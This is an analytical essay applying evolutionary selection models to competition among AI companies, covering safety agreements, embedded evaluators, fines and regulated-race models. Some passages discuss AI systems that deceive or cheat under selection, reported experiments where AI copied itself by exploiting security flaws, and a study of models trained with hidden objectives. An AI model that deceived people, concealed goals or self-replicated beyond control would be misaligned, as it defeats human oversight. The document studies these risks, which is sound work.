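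Dogs may show the opposite delay, with size increasing faster than defences against cancer. In modern European breeds, cancer's share of deaths rises from 17% at a body weight of 10 kg to 29% at 50 kg. *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis* (da Silva, 2026) compared these breeds, most of them less than 200 years old, with seven ancient breeds that have had over 500 years to adapt. At the same weight, ancient breeds live about 1.3 years longer and have smaller litters, as expected if they put more resources into suppressing cancer and fewer into reproduction. But only three of the ancient breeds have usable cancer data. Two of the seven, the dingo and the New Guinea singing dog, live mainly in the wild, so their litters may be small for reasons unrelated to cancer.

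## What would count as groups, fitness and mixing among AI firms

To apply the Price equation to AI companies, someone has to choose the members, the groups, the trait, the measure of fitness and how the trait lasts from one year to the next. AI companies have no obvious group boundaries, whereas biologists seldom have to decide where one group ends and the next begins, because a gene belongs to a genome and a worker bee to a hive.

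Economists have made some of these choices for ordinary firms. *Population Thinking, Price's Equation and the Analysis of Economic Evolution* (2004) divides change within an industry into a selection effect, due to some firms growing faster than others, and an innovation effect, due to changes in the firms themselves. Each firm counts as the offspring of the same firm a year earlier, so the innovation effect is the transmission term in the Price equation. For AI firms, the trait could be safety effort, such as the share of its budget a firm spends on testing and securing models.

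### One set of companies, three answers

Suppose four companies start at the same size. Two are in country X and two in country Y, and one in each country has signed a voluntary safety agreement.

| Company | Country | Signed | Safety share of budget | Size after a year (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | X | Yes | 20% | 2.0 |
| Q | X | No | 10% | 2.6 |
| R | Y | Yes | 10% | 1.2 |
| S | Y | No | 0% | 1.8 |

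Average safety spending, weighted by company size, rises from 10% to 10.26%. The Price equation divides this rise of 0.26 percentage points differently depending on how the companies are grouped.

| Groups | F_ST | Between groups | Within groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two countries | 0.5 | +1.05 | −0.79 | +0.26 |
| Signers and non-signers | 0.5 | −0.79 | +1.05 | +0.26 |
| All four together | 0 | 0 | +0.26 | +0.26 |

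The companies seem to show between-group selection for caution when they are grouped by country, and against it when they are grouped by agreement. The arithmetic is correct and F_ST is the same in both cases. If companies in country X grow faster only because electricity is cheap there, the countries are pseudo-groups, like the herds of fast and slow deer.

Any reason for preferring one grouping has to come from outside the equation. Frank's test was whether the members of a group affect each other's success, so it matters who benefits when an AI company is careful. If the benefit is that customers come to trust a country's AI products, the country is a reasonable group. If the benefit is avoiding a catastrophe that would hurt everyone, every rival in the world shares it, and all the companies form one group. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a declaration by governments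 and AI companies, describes the risks of frontier models (the most capable ones) as "inherently global". In the earlier simulations of people harvesting a single global resource, selection usually opposed restraint at both levels because the benefit of restraint went to everyone.

With only one group, the between-group term is zero by definition. Unless caution attracts customers or investors, it then needs support from outside rules or from policing that benefits the company doing it. But self-interested policing is weaker here than in Frank's model, where a member that polices gains less than its neighbours and policing spreads only because that member's group outcompetes others. In a single worldwide group, a company in the same position would become more profitable but lose market share. It might still police if it cared about profit, but probably not if it cared mainly about staying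 ahead.

### Companies in the same country

Countries are the easiest groups to define, and a government can restrict all the companies in its territory. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that the US government asked OpenAI in 2026 to limit early access to its GPT-5.6 model to trusted partners, after telling Anthropic to restrict two of its models.

But companies in the same country can be each other's closest rivals. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* describes a case from early 2026. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, although it said it shared many of Anthropic's safety concerns.

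This looks like within-group selection against caution only if fitness is measured by government contracts. Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the refusal, so the decision seems to have increased the company's fitness as measured by new users.

### The Paris Call and its unclear boundary

A voluntary agreement seems to define a group by its list of members, but the Paris Call's list changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments, ten companies and four civil-society organisations as signers on 9 November, and says the statement is open to new endorsements. On 10 November, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) named nine governments and nine companies, also as signers on 9 November. It added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United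 Kingdom, and no longer listed Sakana AI, a Japanese company. The Dutch and French versions of the statement include verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version doesn't.

The agreement also groups companies differently than national law does. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, but the US government did not, although its Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that China, Google and Meta did not sign either. An American company can therefore be grouped with the French company Mistral under the agreement and with Google under US law.

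It's also unclear how much signing changes what developers do. They promise to disclose known risks and to have ways of shutting down their models, but the agreement sets no shared limits on risk. If the signers would have done these things anyway, they are another pseudo-group. Researchers could test this by comparing signers with similar non-signers before and after November 2026.

Companies that didn't sign, such as Google and Meta, would also get some of the benefits. The signers agreed to publish non-sensitive results of their safety evaluations and to create a public repository, which might include testing tools. Sharing these would be good for safety, but it would give signers little advantage over non-signers, so it would do little to strengthen between-group selection.

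### Teams, people and AI systems inside a company

Teams inside a company could also be the groups. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) applies the Price equation to teams of people and AI systems. A person's fitness could be measured by promotions, pay or influence, and an AI system's by how widely the company uses it or how much computing power it receives. Fitness is separate from performance, because a team can do excellent work and still lose its budget.

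Harré adds two terms to the equation, one for the covariance between people's fitness and AI systems' performance, and one for the covariance between AI systems' fitness and people's performance. These could usefully describe who works with the best tools, but they don't follow from the Price equation, which pairs each member's fitness with its own trait. Suppose a company consists of one person with a performance of 1 and one AI system with a performance of 2. If the person's role stays the same size and the AI system's triples, average performance weighted by role size rises from 1.5 to 1.75. All of Harré's terms are zero, though, because there is only one company and only one member of each kind. The equation lacks a term for the difference between the average person and the average AI system, which could matter a great deal if companies replace people with AI.

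Harré also models how rules spread among companies. In one example, members play a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each repeated defection brings a larger penalty until defecting no longer benefits the defector. Companies' rules spread if their benefit to performance outweighs the burden of running them. In this part of the model, companies with the same rules belong to the same group, so all the variation in rules lies between groups by definition. The model therefore can't show how much of the variation lies between real groups such as countries.

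The case studies include trading firms, internet governance and lobster fishing, but Harré doesn't calculate the terms of the equation for any of them. Another case is a scheduling system at Amazon that assigned workers to shifts less than eight hours apart. Amazon eventually abandoned the system. Harré treats this as selection against bad rules, but gives no evidence that Amazon declined relative to companies with better ones. A company that changes its own rules contributes to the transmission term.

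*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using corporate documents, public statements and reports of disputes. Frimpong concludes that ethics reviewers can keep their formal role while losing influence over decisions, for example because faster releases leave less time for review. This is weak evidence that competition is the cause, because all four companies face intense competition, which leaves no comparison group. A better test would use the headcounts and budgets of safety and ethics teams and the number of releases that reviewers delayed, all of which companies could collect.

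### Growth, and companies that change their minds

Revenue, computing power, users and market value are all possible measures of fitness, and a company can do well on one but badly on another. It can also buy more computing power with investors' money while losing money. The title of Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe's *The reason why profitable firms do not necessarily grow* (2014) suggests that profit and growth can diverge even in ordinary industries.

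Companies also persist and grow instead of reproducing. That may not be a serious obstacle, since *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that selection can work on things that persist and alter their surroundings. But the lack of reproduction does limit the kind of selection possible between groups. Countries and agreements don't produce offspring, so their fitness has to be the average growth of their members, as in MLS1.

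A bigger problem is that safety effort can change faster than companies grow or shrink. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that an outside review found leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. If P, Q and R in the example each cut safety spending by one percentage point, and S still spent nothing, the transmission term would be −0.76, almost three times the size of the selection effect. The average would fall to 9.50%.

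Competition can cause such cuts without any company losing customers. Axios reports that Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a potentially catastrophic model. Its revised policy commits it to delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If a rival caught up, Anthropic could drop the delay before losing any customers. In the Price equation, this change would count as transmission, even though competition had caused it. A small within-group selection term would therefore be weak evidence that competition was harmless.

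### Variation and mixing

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is a published measure of how much safety practice varies among AI companies. *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that seven experts graded nine companies for the summer 2026 edition and that Anthropic led in five of six areas. But *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (AFP, 2026) reports that the industry as a whole did badly on existential threats. If every company does badly in the area that matters most, there is little good practice for selection to spread.

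Nine companies are also too few for a reliable F_ST. Assigning them to two blocs at random would produce an F_ST of 0.125 on average, about twice the median cultural F_ST between neighbouring countries. The thresholds that depend on the number of groups would be just as hard to apply to two or three blocs.

Mixing among AI companies takes several forms, and they don't all spread the same traits. Employees who change jobs may bring their old habits or adopt new ones. In distillation, developers train one model on the outputs of another, which can transfer the other model's abilities without its developer's safety spending. Open weights are model parameters that anyone can download, and users can remove such a model's safeguards while keeping its abilities. A shared safety standard can spread careful practice without spreading abilities.

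Mixing can therefore raise safety effort even as it removes differences between groups. If both companies in country Y increased their safety spending by ten percentage points to match X's standards, both countries would average 15%. The variance between them and the between-group term would both fall to zero. But the unweighted average across all four companies would rise from 10% to 15%, a far larger increase than selection produced in the example.

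The table classifies a parameter as measured if there is a published figure, measurable if someone could collect one, and undefined if its value depends on a choice nobody has settled.

| Parameter | What there is to count | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Nine companies in the 2026 index | Measured for that list, but "frontier" has no fixed boundary |
| Blocs | Countries, alliances or signers | Undefined |
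| Spread of safety practice | Expert grades in six areas | Measured, though grades are only a proxy for effort |
| F_ST of safety practice | Grades within and between blocs | Undefined until someone chooses the blocs |
| Fitness | Growth in revenue, computing power or users | Each is measurable, but the right choice is undefined |
| Staff moves | Employment records | Measurable |
| Distillation | Training records | Measurable by the companies, hard for outsiders |
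| Open weights | Downloads and modified versions | Measurable |
| Shared standards | Signatures, and changes in practice afterwards | Signatures measured, changes measurable |

### The dispute over evolvable AI

Much of the published debate about AI and natural selection concerns AI systems rather than the companies that make them. In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI systems will meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection (variation, differences in fitness and inheritance), and that competition would then favour selfish systems.

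Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that meeting these minimal conditions doesn't make AI development much like evolution in the wild. Engineers redesign systems in large leaps and choose which versions to keep, much as breeders choose docile animals. Sharing improvements across different lines of AI systems also weakens natural selection, because advantages don't stay within one line. However, they agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems that reproduced without human supervision could be very dangerous.

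Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, who co-wrote a book on major transitions with Maynard Smith, argued in 2026 that this danger deserves more attention. Their abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They argue that selfish replication in ecosystem scenarios reliably leads to cheating and deception, even in very simple systems.

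Boudry accepts the distinction. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he writes that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. He and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry disagree mainly about how close the ecosystem scenario is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), the three cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting security flaws. They also argue that breeding can go wrong, because developers can test only how a complex system behaves and may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

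Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also selected for visible traits without understanding the genetics. He adds that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, since its future spread doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds. This seems too strong, because developers keep and build on models that do well in tests and please users. Deception that improved those results could spread even if the model had no interest in its own survival.

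In a breeder scenario, the companies set the criteria by which AI systems survive, so competition that rewards speed over caution can change what the companies breed for. None of these papers models both levels together.

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, asks a different question, whether humans and AI could together become a new kind of individual. He describes current language models as having "persistence without descent", because they improve through retraining without reproducing. On that view, today's models are not yet an evolving population in the usual sense.

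Boudry supports his opponents' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. Milder cases would be harder to regulate. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators first need a reproducible way to tell when an AI deployment has become evolvable enough to require controls.

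## Detection, penalties and sharing in the oversight of AI firms

Policing depends on detecting cheats. To measure how well honeybees do this, Ratnieks and Visscher planted worker-laid eggs and counted how many survived. For AI companies, the closest equivalent is the probability that outsiders find out when a company neglects safety. There seems to be no figure for this probability, but it must depend heavily on what evaluators can see and publish.

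### What evaluators can see and publish

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) introduced a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. However, Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

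Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence, but readers can't check much of the reasoning. The evidence that outsiders need to check an AI company would often help its rivals too, whereas a honeybee that smells another worker's egg doesn't learn how to lay better eggs.

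OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. The programme that OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* is narrower than that. Its four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give some of its terms.

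| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Anthropic can redact sensitive findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and researchers | OpenAI can redact confidential information; findings from conversations with employees need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence |
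| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected safety tests | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models that only OpenAI uses |

Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee, which has the power to act, could therefore learn of a problem in an internal model without the public learning of it.

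NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that assessors can ask to talk to more employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. He adds that Goodfire's part looks like contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

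By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were disputing the scope of the pilot. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research said OpenAI had reduced it to "one part of one model's training", and that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Nightingale think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding, according to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026).

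*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 Anthropic study, suggests that access makes a large difference to detection. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. Four teams are too few to give a reliable detection rate, but the same method could be used to estimate it. Companies could plant known faults in training runs or safety records, much as Ratnieks and Visscher planted eggs, and count how many the embedded evaluators found.

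### Fines and what they would have to exceed

The EU AI Act has the largest fines. The European Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The limit for banned uses of AI is 7% or €35 million, again whichever is higher. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act sets a limit of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but it takes effect only on 1 January 2027. The Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models dates from August 2026, so there is very little history for estimating how often a violation leads to a fine.

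A fine deters a company that cares only about money if

detection rate × fine > gain from cutting safety

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the legal limits. A company has annual revenue of $50 billion and would gain $200 million by skipping some safety tests. It has a 25% chance of being caught and would pay the maximum fine if caught.

| | Maximum fine | Share of revenue | Expected fine | Detection rate needed to deter |
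|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 0.002% | $0.25 million | Impossible |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | 0.006% | $0.75 million | Impossible |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | $1.5 billion | 3% | $375 million | 13% |

California's fines would deter this company only if a court could count the skipped tests as more than 800 separate violations. The European fine would be enough here, but if releasing a model first were worth $2 billion, it would be too small even if detection were certain. Regulators may impose far less than the maximum, but a company that breaks the law may also lose customers, staff or government contracts.

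SB 53 also covers less than the example assumes. The penalties in the models are for low effort, whereas the law mostly penalises concealment and broken promises. A company violates it by failing to publish required documents, making false statements about risk, failing to report serious incidents or departing from its own published safety framework. A company that openly weakens its framework and explains why may not be breaking the law.

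Honeybees remove the gain from cheating by eating the egg a cheating worker lays, and legumes do so by cutting off supplies to a cheating root nodule. The closest counterpart in AI oversight is the European Commission's power to order a company to restrict a model's availability in the EU or withdraw it from the market. Withdrawal could deter a company that would treat any fine as a business expense.

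Companies may do some safety work without the threat of penalties. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that competition has rewarded companies for making models behave better. He cites automated tests in which models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI misbehaved less over the course of 2025. His argument is plausible for behaviour that customers notice, but less so for precautions they never see, such as securing a model that only employees use. Jan Leike of Anthropic praised the tests for giving developers a score to improve, but this is also a reason to expect less progress on whatever the tests leave out.

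### Who pays for the policing

Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture will evaluate Anthropic's models. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. METR relies on donations, although AI companies have given it access to models and free use of them. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing.

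None of this spending corresponds closely to the cost of policing, k, in Frank's models, where a member uses its own resources to restrain the whole group. A company that pays for its own evaluators restrains itself and perhaps reassures its rivals. A pooled fund to evaluate every company would be a closer match. Unless contributions were compulsory, though, it would bring back second-order free riding, because each company could contribute less and still benefit from the inspection of its rivals.

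Suppose, though, that five equal companies form a group and one of them considers policing all five. Relatedness is then 1/5, so by Frank's condition, r < 1 − k, policing is worthwhile if k is below 0.8, meaning that each 1% of full policing effort uses less than 0.8% of the company's resources. Anthropic's planned spending of about $200 million a year with Accenture would be 0.4% of the hypothetical $50 billion in revenue.

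The figure of 0.8 is based on the assumption that unpoliced competition has already destroyed 80% of what the five companies could have produced together, as happens with five unrelated members in Frank's model. It is not a forecast. If competition destroys a share z instead, the limit is rz/(1 − z) in Brandvain and Wade's version of the condition. If policing takes a fixed amount however well the group is doing, as El Mouden and colleagues suggest it might, the limit is rz.

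| Joint output lost to competition | Limit on k, Frank's assumption | Limit on k, fixed cost |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 5% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Nobody knows which row applies to AI companies. Their revenues are growing, so there is little sign that competition has destroyed most of what they could earn. A catastrophe would mostly harm the public, and in this model a company would have no reason to count that harm.

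Frank's model also assumes that the group competes with other groups, but the five companies may have no rival group. Policing in the model divides resources equally among members, whereas no evaluator divides revenue equally among companies, and real companies differ greatly in size. Competitors that agree to punish one of their number may also break competition law.

### Sharing that mostly isn't binding

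The best-known proposal for sharing by AI companies is the windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues put forward in 2020. A company would sign a contract to give away part of its profits if they became enormous. Such sharing has little in common with the sharing rate, τ, in Bowles's models. One illustrative schedule takes nothing from profits below 0.1% of world output, which is more than $100 billion a year, and half of any profits above 10% of world output. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic had had two consecutive profitable quarters by September 2026, so it would be unlikely to owe anything soon. The contract would be binding, but no leading AI company seems to have signed one.

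A windfall clause would also work differently from a common pot. Suppose two companies make profits of 20 and 10. If each gives half to charity, they keep 10 and 5, so one still has twice as much as the other. If they pool half and divide it equally, they end up with 17.5 and 12.5. Giving money to outsiders weakens selection between companies only if the most profitable ones give a larger share, as they would under O'Keefe's schedule.

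In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, and a rival could probably not have enforced the promise in court. OpenAI also legally capped its investors' returns, but removed the cap when it restructured in 2025.

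Companies more often share safety research. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes this as part of a "Race to the Top", in which rivals adopt published safety techniques and copy practices that attract good staff. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. Such sharing could spread careful habits, but it doesn't change the differences in revenue, so it isn't reproductive leveling. It's also voluntary, and METR's redacted report suggests that companies will hold back results that could speed up a rival.

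### Leading companies that ask for limits on everyone

A company that slows down alone risks falling behind, so several have asked for limits that would also bind their rivals. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower gains in AI capabilities and warned that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom. Amodei's second essay proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

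On the day of that essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Companies could improve their models through more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, and still keep within the limit, much as honeybee workers evade policing when their eggs pass for the queen's.

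Karpf accepts that commercial racing is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who says technology companies often call for one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Bores cites OpenAI's efforts in several states to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. Frank's idea that the strongest members gain most from order would fit these criticisms.

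Whether a limit helps the leader depends on its form. Suppose that a leading company scores 100 on some scale of capability, a rival scores 80, and both gain 20 points a year, so the leader is one year ahead. A speed limit of 10 points a year would keep the gap at 20 points and stretch the lead to two years. A ceiling of 110 would stop the leader after six months, and the rival would catch up a year later. Amodei's speed limit seems closer to the first design, and Altman and Brockman's proposal to the second. But if companies can pass the ceiling by proving that they have good safeguards, the ceiling would favour the companies that can best afford them. So it is reasonable to suspect self-interest behind some designs, but that doesn't mean the limits would be bad for safety.

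The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, rejects a pause because China wouldn't join it. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that a country gains little by giving up safety rules, because leads don't last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. This weakens the case for racing, but it also supports part of Bessent's worry, because a country that slowed down alone could fall behind just as quickly.

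### Models of regulated races

In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), the computer scientist The Anh Han and colleagues studied when regulation helps in such races. In their model, companies compete for a prize worth far more than their earnings along the way. An unsafe company works s times as fast as a safe one but loses everything with probability p. The table shows average earnings per unit of time, with two safe rivals earning 1 each.

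| | Against a safe company | Against an unsafe company |
|---|---|---|
| Safe company | 1 | 0 |
| Unsafe company | 2s(1 − p) | s(1 − p) |

Two safe companies earn more than two unsafe ones if p is above 1 − 1/s. But safety tends to spread only if a safe company does better on average than an unsafe one against an even mixture of both types. That requires 3s(1 − p) < 1, so p must be above 1 − 1/(3s).

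If unsafe companies are 50% faster, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, companies choose safety without regulation. Between the thresholds, they take risks that leave them all worse off, so regulation helps. Below 33%, Han and colleagues consider compulsory safety to be over-regulation, because companies would earn more by taking the risk.

This conclusion is based only on the companies' gains and losses. If a disaster also caused public harm equal to the value of the prize, the threshold for over-regulation would fall from 33% to 17%. If the harm were ten times as large, the threshold would be 3%. For technologies that could cause a catastrophe, the warning about over-regulation therefore applies to a much smaller range of risks than the 33% threshold suggests.

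The group later studied ways to avoid this problem. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments Through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2021) finds that punishing unsafe companies can reduce innovation when the risk is low, while rewarding safe ones avoids this. In *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (2022), companies choose whether to pledge safety, and only those that break a pledge face sanctions. This produced good outcomes in every version of a short race that the researchers considered. SB 53 similarly penalises companies that depart from their own frameworks, but it requires large developers to publish one. The model's measure of good outcomes again excludes harm to the public from companies that never make a pledge.

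Other models treat the regulators as players with their own interests. In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and Han find that paying private regulators only for catching violations can backfire, because companies adapt to the current level of scrutiny and regulators then have little reason to develop better tests. They recommend paying regulators unless they miss a violation they should have found. Planting faults would be one way to check whether regulators miss violations. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), by Zainab Alalawi and colleagues, adds users to the model. In this version, regulation works if regulating isn't too expensive and users trust AI only when regulators are effective.

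In *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, Chakraborty (2026) also finds that both too little and too much governance do harm, but the simulations cover relations between people and AI systems rather than competition between companies. The freedom of AI systems to develop counts as a benefit in these simulations, so strict governance looks worse partly by definition.

The table uses the same three categories as the earlier one for groups and mixing.

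| Parameter | Nearest counterpart | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of planted faults that evaluators find | Measurable |
| Penalty | Maximum fines, and fines imposed | Maximums measured; the rest measurable as cases arise |
| Gain from cutting safety | Money and time saved, and sales gained | Measurable by companies, hard for outsiders |
| Cost of policing, k | Spending on evaluators | Planned spending partly measured, but a unit of policing is undefined |
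| Relatedness, r | One divided by the number of equal companies | Undefined until someone chooses the group |
| Output lost to competition, z | Earnings and safety lost through racing | Undefined |
| Sharing rate, τ | Profits that rivals pool and divide | Measurable, and apparently close to zero |
| Limit on capability | Perplexity or another score | Perplexity measured, but the right score is undefined |
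| Harm to the public | Expected damage from an AI disaster | Undefined |
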